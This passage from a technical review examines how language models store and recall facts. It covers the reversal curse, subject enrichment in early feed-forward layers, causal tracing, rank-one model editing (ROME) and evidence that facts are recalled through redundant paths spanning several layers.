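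Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove the reversal curse for a single matrix trained on many pairs in both directions and on one pair in the forward direction only. If the token vectors have enough dimensions, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the missing reverse stays high. The matrix does not learn a general rule of reversal from the other pairs.

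Storing facts in the geometry of the embeddings does not necessarily make them recallable in reverse. In the account of Ravfogel and colleagues, the subject's vector contains a code for the object, but nothing puts the subject into the object's vector. Only a symmetric score, such as the dot product of two vectors from one shared table, would automatically give the reverse association. The near-zero accuracies on reversed questions are therefore evidence against purely symmetric storage of these facts.

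Most remedies make the model predict the subject from the object during training:

- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, since many facts are so rare that they appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.
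- Other methods change the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, against 0% for Llama.
- Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, avoid reversed facts altogether. They add statements that carry no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob".

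Ma and colleagues' method raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" from almost 0% to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names but only 10% for three-token names. The plainer wording "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work and often led the model to repeat the name in the question.

The curse persists under ordinary next-token training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found reversal accuracy near 0% for it on four benchmarks, although most other facts in the training data appeared in both directions. They compared two remedies that hide words and train the model to restore them, one with BERT-style models, which can attend in both directions, and one that adds masked text to next-token training:

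| Benchmark | BERT-style masking | Next-token training with masked text | Either method, if the subject is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple synthetic facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the model must be trained to predict subjects, and that seeing the whole statement is not enough. Even with this training, the model seems to store the two directions separately. Inside the feed-forward layers, the state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a linear probe could not reliably distinguish a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts. The probe would have missed a nonlinear link between the two.

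Separate storage also affects editing. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an edit can change the answer in one direction without changing the reverse answer, even in diffusion language models, which can fill in any part of a text.

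## How facts are loaded onto the subject

In a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", any facts in the hidden state at "Davis" must be added before the prompt names a relation. Pretrained models seem to first use attention to gather the tokens of the name at its last position, then use feed-forward layers to add the person's attributes to the hidden state there.

### Assembling the name

Since many people share a surname, the model can't look up the right person's facts until the state at "Davis" also contains the first name. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studies the same problem for English words that the tokenizer splits into fragments. It traces the process in Llama2-7B to layer 1 by patching activations between paired prompts. Attention carries a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one, in several steps if necessary, and the feed-forward layer combines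 it with the last fragment's own embedding. Twelve models from eight families use the same two stages, but at different depths. The process takes one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for every position, such as GPT-2.

The hidden state at a name's last token doesn't retain the whole name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tests how well a name can be regenerated from its hidden states, and finds that the average of the states at all its tokens works better than the last state alone. But last-token states from middle layers work better than the average of the raw token embeddings (up to 64% against 51%), so they contain more than the combined embeddings of the name's tokens. A model only has to identify the person to recall a fact, so losing part of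 the spelling may have little effect on recall.

### Attributes in the hidden state

The best-known evidence for enrichment comes from the 2023 study of recall by Geva and colleagues. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each. They applied the unembedding to the hidden state at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, the list at layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". To score such lists automatically, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and removed common words and word fragments. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that appear among the remaining words.

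At the subject's last token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher at that token than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. The token embeddings account for only part of this rate. The best single token embedding in a name averaged 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J, and the mean of a name's token embeddings gave 4% and 11.5%.

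To find out which layers add the attributes, Geva and colleagues zeroed the output of either the attention or the feed-forward layers at this position, for ten layers in a row. Zeroing the early feed-forward layers lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%.

A state can contain many related words that the model never uses. Geva and colleagues therefore also gave later attention layers outdated subject states from layers 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20, which the model had only partly enriched. They counted an extraction as successful if some attention layer's update to the final position, decoded with the unembedding, had the model's eventual answer as its top token. Without any intervention, this happened for 68% of GPT-2's prompts. Outdated subject states cut successful extraction by up to 50%, while outdated states at other positions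 reduced it less.

The patching result is stronger evidence than the attributes rate, which is a rough measure. The rate can count words from Wikipedia that are not attributes of the subject, and it relies on the unembedding, which reads early states only approximately. Geva and colleagues doubt that improvement in this approximation explains the whole rise, since the rate also increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. Zeroing ten layers may also produce states unlike any that occurred in training, so some of the 88% could be general damage. The model itself produced the patched states, although attention receives them at a layer where they would not normally appear.

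### The same tests on newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) runs similar tests on 17 models, with 100 CounterFact prompts per model. It blocks five consecutive layers at the subject's last token and counts how many of the model's top tokens are still related to the subject. Blocking early feed-forward layers sharply reduced the count in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, blocking early attention also caused a large drop. The paper concludes that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

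However, early attention also assembles the name. Without early attention, the feed-forward layers receive only the name's last token and look up an incomplete name. This would lower the count even if attention stored no facts.

Another experiment by Choe and colleagues, a variant of causal tracing, fits this explanation. They restored a clean hidden state at the subject but kept the output of one kind of layer noisy. In the Qwen model, this removed 84% of the restoration's benefit for the most important feed-forward layer, but only 8% for the most important attention layer. They think the attention figure is too low, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. Results also differ within model families. LLaMA-3.2-3B depends on early attention much as the Qwen models do, and one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. Early feed-forward layers therefore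 matter in newer models too, but it is unclear whether early attention adds facts or only assembles names.

Diffusion language models also keep the fact at the subject through most of their layers. In a test with 194 examples, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* found that restoring the subject's states strongly affected the answer up to about layer 24. The answer position became more influential than the subject only in about layers 25 to 28.

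### A small circuit for athletes and their sports

In the series *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain completely how a model looks up one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They gave the open model Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by one worked example about golf. The dataset contained 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

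They then simplified the model until three steps remained:

1. In layers 0 and 1, attention moves the embeddings of the earlier name tokens to the last one. For names of two tokens, the result is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.
2. The feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a state from which a linear readout can recover the sport.
3. Later attention heads, above all one in layer 16, transfer the sport to the end of the prompt.

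For the third step, the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout computed from that head's weights and the unembedding. The readout gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. When they applied it to earlier layers, it was already right for about 90% of athletes by layer 6, so most of the lookup must happen before then.

The team isolated the lookup with two further simplifications. They removed the text before the name, and they replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. Neither change lowered accuracy much. With both, the readout was right for up to 94% of athletes, or 85% if the lookup ended at layer 6. A feed-forward layer processes one position at a time, so in this reduced circuit the sport can only come from the name and the weights.

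### How much the earlier text matters

Because the readout works on a bare name, Pythia must be adding the sport even when nothing in the prompt suggests that sport is relevant. In a more general test, Google DeepMind cut ordinary texts to their last five tokens and compared the hidden states with those from the full texts. The states were much more alike in early layers than in later ones, but not identical even in early layers, so these layers mostly process nearby tokens, with some influence from further back.

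For facts that change over time, earlier text can affect which attribute the model adds to the subject. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. When they stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the year in the early to middle layers, the probability of the right answer fell.

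Niwa and colleagues then took two prompts that differed only in the year and patched the state at the subject's last token from the first run into the second. This raised the score of the club for the first prompt's year and lowered the score of the club for the second's, while the scores of clubs from other years hardly changed. A general "2010" component, estimated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of this effect, so most of the change was specific to the subject. Enrichment can therefore begin to select an attribute if the relevant context comes before the name, although they found that the final position also reads the year directly. For a stable fact such as an athlete's sport, the bare name is enough.

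### Hypotheses about the neurons

The DeepMind team mainly wanted to explain how the neurons in layers 2 to 6 perform the lookup. As with the facts about Ana and Ben, a linear map is not enough. If it gave Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan high scores for basketball, it would also give a high score to at least one of the invented players Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The network must therefore detect the combination of first name and surname. This is a logical AND, which a single ReLU neuron can compute.

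The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each compute such combinations directly from the name tokens, and that each neuron writes every known fact about the people it responds to. Google DeepMind tested three of its predictions, and all three failed:

- The five layers should work independently of one another. But performance dropped when the team cut the connections between pairs of layers, especially those from layer 2.
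- A neuron that matters for one fact about Michael Jordan should matter for all of them. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers are both years.
- The neurons that write the sport should compute the AND themselves, but most of it was already present in their inputs.

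For the last test, let $A$ mean that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the surname is Jordan, and let $E$ be a neuron's average activation. The team measured the non-linear excess:

$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B)$$

This is 0 if the two names contribute separately and 1 for a perfect AND. The team computed the excess before and after a neuron's activation function to measure how much of it the neuron had added. The median share was about 23%, so much of the combining must have happened in earlier layers.

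The second hypothesis, called "hash and lookup", allows for such intermediate steps. The first few layers would turn each name into a nearly random vector, with little overlap even between names that share a token. Later layers would then map these vectors to sports. If the first stage were purely random, a linear probe on those layers would do no better than chance, and they would process known and unknown names alike. But the probe improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5, and the feed-forward outputs were larger for known names.

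These results rule out the strict version of the hypothesis. In a looser version, the early layers scramble the names and also add some information about the sport. The team considered this version plausible but very hard to disprove. The feed-forward layers do break up the simple sum of first name and surname. Their outputs were 60–70% of the way from a linear response to one with no linear structure left.

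One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, has a partly readable role. It responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its output with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It partly amplifies information about baseball that is already in the state. However, it also responds to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links", and it is one of about 50,000 neurons in the five layers.

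### Why the lookup may have no simpler steps

The Google DeepMind team stopped without a neuron-level explanation and argues that one may not exist for this kind of task. A network that classifies images can compute useful intermediate features, such as edges, because many images share them. But knowing which team LeBron James plays for doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. If facts are completely unrelated, no shared feature helps predict them, so a network gains nothing by computing one as an intermediate step.

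Each neuron in such a network can still be described exactly by listing its activation for every athlete, say 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. Each list is a small lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of these tables, which training has adjusted until the right answer gets the highest total. In an image classifier, a short description such as "responds to a vertical edge on the left" may replace a neuron's long list of images, but the argument is that no such shorter description exists for unrelated facts.

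This argument is about the meaning of intermediate states, so it doesn't rule out a general explanation of how the storage works. In the layer that Nichani and colleagues constructed, the keys are random and no neuron means anything on its own, yet a short formula explains why the layer recalls its facts. The DeepMind team also considered explanations of this type, such as that every neuron is a weak classifier and the layer adds up their results. They saw no efficient way to search for the right explanation, since each hypothesis they rejected had close variants that their tests had not ruled out.

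Many real facts also follow rules of thumb. Most English nouns form their plural with "s", and a model has to memorise exceptions such as "child". A probe can do better than an uninformed guess at predicting an athlete's sport from the last name token alone. A lookup may therefore include some readable steps that use these regularities, even if the exceptions must be stored in a table.

### Single neurons for famous names

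Later work found clearer roles for individual neurons, at least for famous subjects. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one entity regardless of the rest of the prompt. They inserted the names of 200 well-known people, places and other entities into phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each entity, they picked the neuron that activated most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5.

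Two interventions tested whether the neurons matter:

- Reversing and amplifying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron reduced a normalised score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12. The score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.
- The group also replaced the name in a question with "X", set the state there to an average over entities, and activated one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, a correct first token was among the top five in 63.3% of cases. It was there in only 1.8% if they activated the wrong neuron or none.

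The second figure may be optimistic, because Yona and colleagues chose the best activation strength separately for each entity. The causal effects were also weaker in the other six models. Some of the neurons may respond to a word or a group of related names, because in the published list Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan.

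These results challenge a purely gradual account of enrichment, since one early neuron can be enough to start the recall of facts about an entity. But that neuron may only identify the entity, with later layers adding the attributes. Yona and colleagues likewise describe such neurons as access points. The results also don't refute the DeepMind findings, which concern a different model and many people who are less famous. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 neurons, too few for every person, place and film in the training data to have its own, and Yona and colleagues found better coverage for popular entities.

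Researchers also break the lookup into features using transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with only a few units active at a time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) applies them to Gemma-2-2B on 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". An automated pipeline groups and labels the active features, and one group is expected to represent the intermediate step, the state (here Texas). The paper also runs the analysis on the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, a related kind of trained decomposition.

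Such methods can show that "Dallas" leads to a feature for Texas, which the model may then use to find the capital. They are less likely to simplify the lookup itself. A transcoder feature for Texas may have a readable label, but it still needs weights that match it to Dallas, Houston and every other city the model can identify as Texan. For unrelated facts, those weights still amount to a lookup table.

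## Where a fact sits: tracing, editing and redundant paths

Even if the individual neurons in a lookup have no readable meaning, it might still be possible to identify the layers that perform it. Researchers have tried to do this by restoring parts of a damaged computation to see which ones bring back the answer, and by rewriting weights to see where an edit changes the fact the model recalls.

### Causal tracing

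Meng and colleagues compare three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and they save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise is three times as large as the normal variation between token embeddings, so the model loses much of its information about the subject.
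3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean hidden state, at one layer and one position. The model computes everything after it as usual.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If it is high, that one state carries enough information to recover much of the probability lost to the corruption.

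"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traces 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state to its original value recovered up to 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss, with the peak at layer 15 on the subject's last token. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected.

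A hidden state contains everything earlier layers have added, so the peak doesn't show whether feed-forward or attention layers produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of feed-forward layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

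In another test, they restored a clean state but held the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. So a clean early state helps only if the middle feed-forward layers can process it, and this processing is complete by the higher layers. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

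Tracing identifies a region more reliably than a layer. The ten-layer window covers a fifth of the model, and the averages hide differences between facts. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, for example, the decisive token was not "Electric", the last in the name. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt expresses the relation. The general pattern still recurs in a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, where *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the experiment and finds the largest difference between feed-forward and attention layers at layers 3 to 10.

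### Rewriting one association

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact by editing one matrix. ROME treats a layer's second matrix, $W$, as a linear associative memory whose keys are the neurons' activations after the nonlinearity and whose values are the layer's outputs.

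Let the columns of $K$ be the existing keys and the columns of $V$ their values. The method assumes that $W$ already fits these pairs as well as possible in the least-squares sense, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The edited matrix $\hat W$ should still fit them as well as it can, but it must also map a new key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$. Solving this constrained problem with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives

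$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. The condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The change is a single outer product, like one term of the Hebbian rule, but it adds only the correction $v_* - Wk_*$, and the factor $C^{-1}$ limits how much the edit changes existing associations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first active in most text and the second rarely, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the new key is (1, 1), the edit changes the output for the common key (1, 0) by about 1% of the correction, compared with 50% without $C^{-1}$.

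Meng and colleagues compute $k_*$ by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. They then use gradient descent to find $v_*$, a vector that makes the model predict the new object when $v_*$ replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to the original, so that the edit doesn't make the model describe the subject as a different kind of thing.

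They tested the edits on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL. The table shows how often the new object became more probable than the old one, and how often the old object stayed more probable for neighbouring subjects that share it:

| Method | New object wins | New object wins in paraphrases | Old object wins for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
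| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Rank-one edit | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The edit also affected the longer texts the model generated. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text in which he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister, while its description of another physicist's field stayed the same. However, volunteers found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than that of a fine-tuned one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports larger side effects in GPT-2 XL, where single edits raised average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, it rose only from 9.46 to 9.59.

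On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the facts are stored there. But gradient descent optimizes $v_*$ for its effect on all the later layers, so a successful edit shows only that some output of this layer can produce the new answer, not that the layer supplied the old one.

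### Tracing hardly predicts where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. They edited each fact separately at nine layers and measured the increase in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. This rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

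At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how well an edit worked was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing shows where to edit, these correlations should be positive. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages somewhat overstate the case, because nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Success on paraphrases varied more within each layer, so it is a fairer test. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in paraphrase success, and tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points.

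Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that seem closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which closely matches the tracing procedure, but even then it added at most 3.2 points. For 74 facts, the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, so they should have been the easiest to locate, but tracing added only 0.2 points for them.

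This is consistent with the averages that Meng and colleagues reported, because middle layers can be the best place to edit on average even if tracing can't identify the best layer for a particular fact. In some models, however, tracing and editing disagree even on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing and editing success correlate across layers at 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. Two other localisation methods agreed with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is not specific to tracing.

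### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. They hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten layers each add 1 to the score of "Seattle". Restoring one of them after corruption would do little, but restoring all ten would bring the answer back. An edit at any layer that adds 15 to the score of "Paris" would change the answer, even if that layer adds nothing to the score of "Seattle".

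They also point out a difficulty with Meng and colleagues' conjecture. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. They cite evidence that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, whereas Meng and colleagues had relied partly on an earlier finding that swapping layers has little effect.

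Holmov and colleagues found evidence that edits do override the old fact and leave it in place. They trained one binary mask, which sets a fixed selection of the edited matrix's weights to zero, to reverse 3,000 different ROME edits. They then applied the mask to edits of facts it had not been trained on:

| Model | Weights removed from the edited matrix | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
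| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% |

Here "reversed" means that the old object again became more probable than the new one. The mask contains no information about these facts, so the old associations must have survived the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer wrote a signal about 35 times as strong as normal, and later attention layers contributed far more to the new answer. The mask removed both effects. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active during new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. But the experiment doesn't show where the old facts survived. They could be in other layers, or in the 85–90% of the edited matrix that the mask leaves intact.

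An edit may also work through a path that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. The network has three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second can affect the output but is always zero in normal runs. For an input of 1, $h = (1, 0, 1)$. Replacing its component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ with the one from a run with an input of 5 changes the hidden values to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output to $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produces the output for an input of 5 without changing the third value, which is the only one that carries the input to the output in normal runs. Its success could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network normally uses the patched direction.

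The same thing happened in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, where patching along certain directions changed the model's answer from one city to another. The effect vanished if the patch left out the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, and patching the layer's entire activation had almost no effect. ROME edits across a wide range of middle layers were also approximately equivalent to interventions along a single direction of this kind. Such edits should therefore exist in many feed-forward layers, whether or not those layers normally help recall the fact.

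A model can have both overriding and idle routes, and either makes a successful edit weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion by searching for the best edit to a model's internal representations at each location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

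### Several layers, and more than one route

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, study, without editing, which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each, all of which the model answered correctly with a single token. Their two operations both patch the hidden states at the subject's tokens.

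The first test, called lock, copies the subject's state after some layer into all higher layers, so that the model doesn't process the subject any further. If the model still gives the right answer, the state already held what the model needed from the subject. In the paper's example, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the earliest layer that passes is layer 9. The earliest passing layer averaged 4.6 for Llama and 8.0 for Qwen, though some facts needed 15 to 20 layers.

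The second operation, isolate, tests whether a subset of layers is enough. The first layer in the subset receives the subject's original embedding, and each later one receives the output of the previous layer in the subset. Every layer in between receives states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

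To find a short path, the algorithm jumps as far ahead as it can without losing the answer, then repeats this from the layer it has reached. For Merkel, it can jump from the embedding to layer 4 but not to layer 5, and from there to layer 8. The results for all prompts were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the subject's state is ready | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding as a step | 5.9 | 8.0 |
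| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Recalling a fact therefore usually takes several layers. Skipping layers is common only in Qwen. In Llama, two-thirds of the paths use every layer up to the point where the state is ready. The average path skips 0.7 layers in Llama and 2.0 in Qwen.

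The final state is necessary but often not sufficient. Replacing it from that layer on with another subject's state destroyed the answer in over 99% of cases. But when Hochman and colleagues kept only the original subject's final state and took all the earlier ones from the other subject, Llama failed on 45% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, other token positions must also draw on the subject's intermediate states. About 15% of paths needed correct information to leave the subject's position as early as layer 0. Hochman and colleagues had not expected this, because the attribute should not exist there yet.

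They found the alternative paths by continuing the search past the layer where the state is first ready. For about a third of the prompts, they could also join the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. The search is greedy and tries only two end points, so it probably misses many other paths.

These results suggest another reason tracing and editing disagree. If recall takes several successive transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any of the necessary ones, even in a layer that doesn't contain the fact. Hochman and colleagues go further and conclude that models store each fact across several layers. Their experiment doesn't establish this because, by their own account, a layer on the path may extract the attribute from its weights, or it may only prepare the subject's state for a later lookup or convert the result into a usable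 form.

The alternative paths are better evidence that models store facts redundantly, because they tend to use much deeper layers. But an alternative path can share some layers with the main one, so a single essential layer could belong to both. Hochman and colleagues also caution that the model may not use these paths in normal runs, and that they could be left over from training. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. In Llama, they ended at layer 13.9 on average when the skipped layers received another subject's state, and at layer 17.7 when those layers received the subject's own latest state. The main paths barely changed.

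### Differences between model families

Choe and colleagues' comparison of 17 models included causal tracing as well as the blocking experiments. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect, and these layers stood out most in the smaller models. DeepSeek's LLaMA-based model behaved like the LLaMA models.

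Meng and colleagues had already seen more early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that models with fewer layers have to gather the name's tokens more quickly. But Choe and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind in GPT-2 Small and Medium, which have even fewer layers, though they did find one in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. The width of the feed-forward layers, the number and type of attention heads, and the size of the vocabulary didn't explain the pattern either.

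Choe and colleagues also repeated the tracing with 100 single-token subjects. The difference between the families remained, so assembling the tokens of a name cannot fully explain why early attention matters more in Qwen. This result doesn't show that Qwen's attention layers store facts, because a token also attends to itself. A clean attention output can therefore bring back information about a corrupted one-token subject, which the feed-forward layers can then use to look up the fact. In all four models they examined most closely, including the Qwen model, keeping a feed-forward layer noisy also removed far more of the restoration's benefit than keeping an attention layer noisy. It is therefore safer to say that Qwen relies more on early attention to recall facts than to say that it stores them there.

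### What "stored in a layer" can still mean

"Where a fact sits" can refer to a stage of processing. In a normal run, the answer depends on what the early and middle layers do at the subject's position, and they finish this work by a certain depth. Tracing in GPT-2 XL and the lock operation in Llama and Qwen both support this. In the models where researchers have separated the components, the feed-forward layers at this stage are usually essential, which fits the evidence on enrichment.

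The phrase can also mean that only one layer's weights contain the fact. No experiment described here establishes this for any fact. An experiment would have to show that the layer supplies the association itself, rather than just preparing or passing on the state, and that no other layer can supply it. Editing layer 6 so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris doesn't establish either point.

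## How the requested attribute is picked out

By the middle layers, the state at "Davis" encodes the trumpet, the birthplace and many other attributes, but the model predicts the next token from the state at the end of the prompt. The model therefore has to select the requested attribute and move it to that position through attention.

### The relation arrives first

Geva and colleagues blocked attention in GPT-2 and GPT-J to find the layers at which each part of the prompt matters. Over several consecutive layers, they stopped the last position from attending either to the subject's tokens or to the other tokens, which express the relation. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers, even when the prompt named the subject first.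 The last position therefore receives information from the relation tokens before it receives any from the subject tokens.

Blocking also made extraction less successful. Without blocking, at least one attention update to the last position had the answer as its top token in 68% of GPT-2 prompts. Blocking the subject's tokens reduced this share to 30%, and blocking the relation's tokens reduced it to 32%. Feed-forward layers at the last position also produced the answer in 31% of prompts, sometimes after an attention layer had already done so.

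Attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. When Geva and colleagues decoded the subject's state with the unembedding, the extracted attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens, whereas it ranks first in the attention output. A few very poor ranks can dominate such an average, so the typical rank may be better. Even when the attribute ranks low, the state may still encode it strongly, because an attention head can read the state along different directions from the unembedding.

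### The linear part of a head

Let $N$ be the last position and $s$ the subject's last token. From the subject, a head adds the vector $A_{Ns}\,W_{OV}\,\gamma(h_s)$ to the last position. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, and we leave the final normalisation aside, this changes the token's score by

$$u_t \cdot A_{Ns}\,W_{OV}\,\gamma(h_s) = A_{Ns}\,\big(W_{OV}^\top u_t\big)\cdot \gamma(h_s)$$

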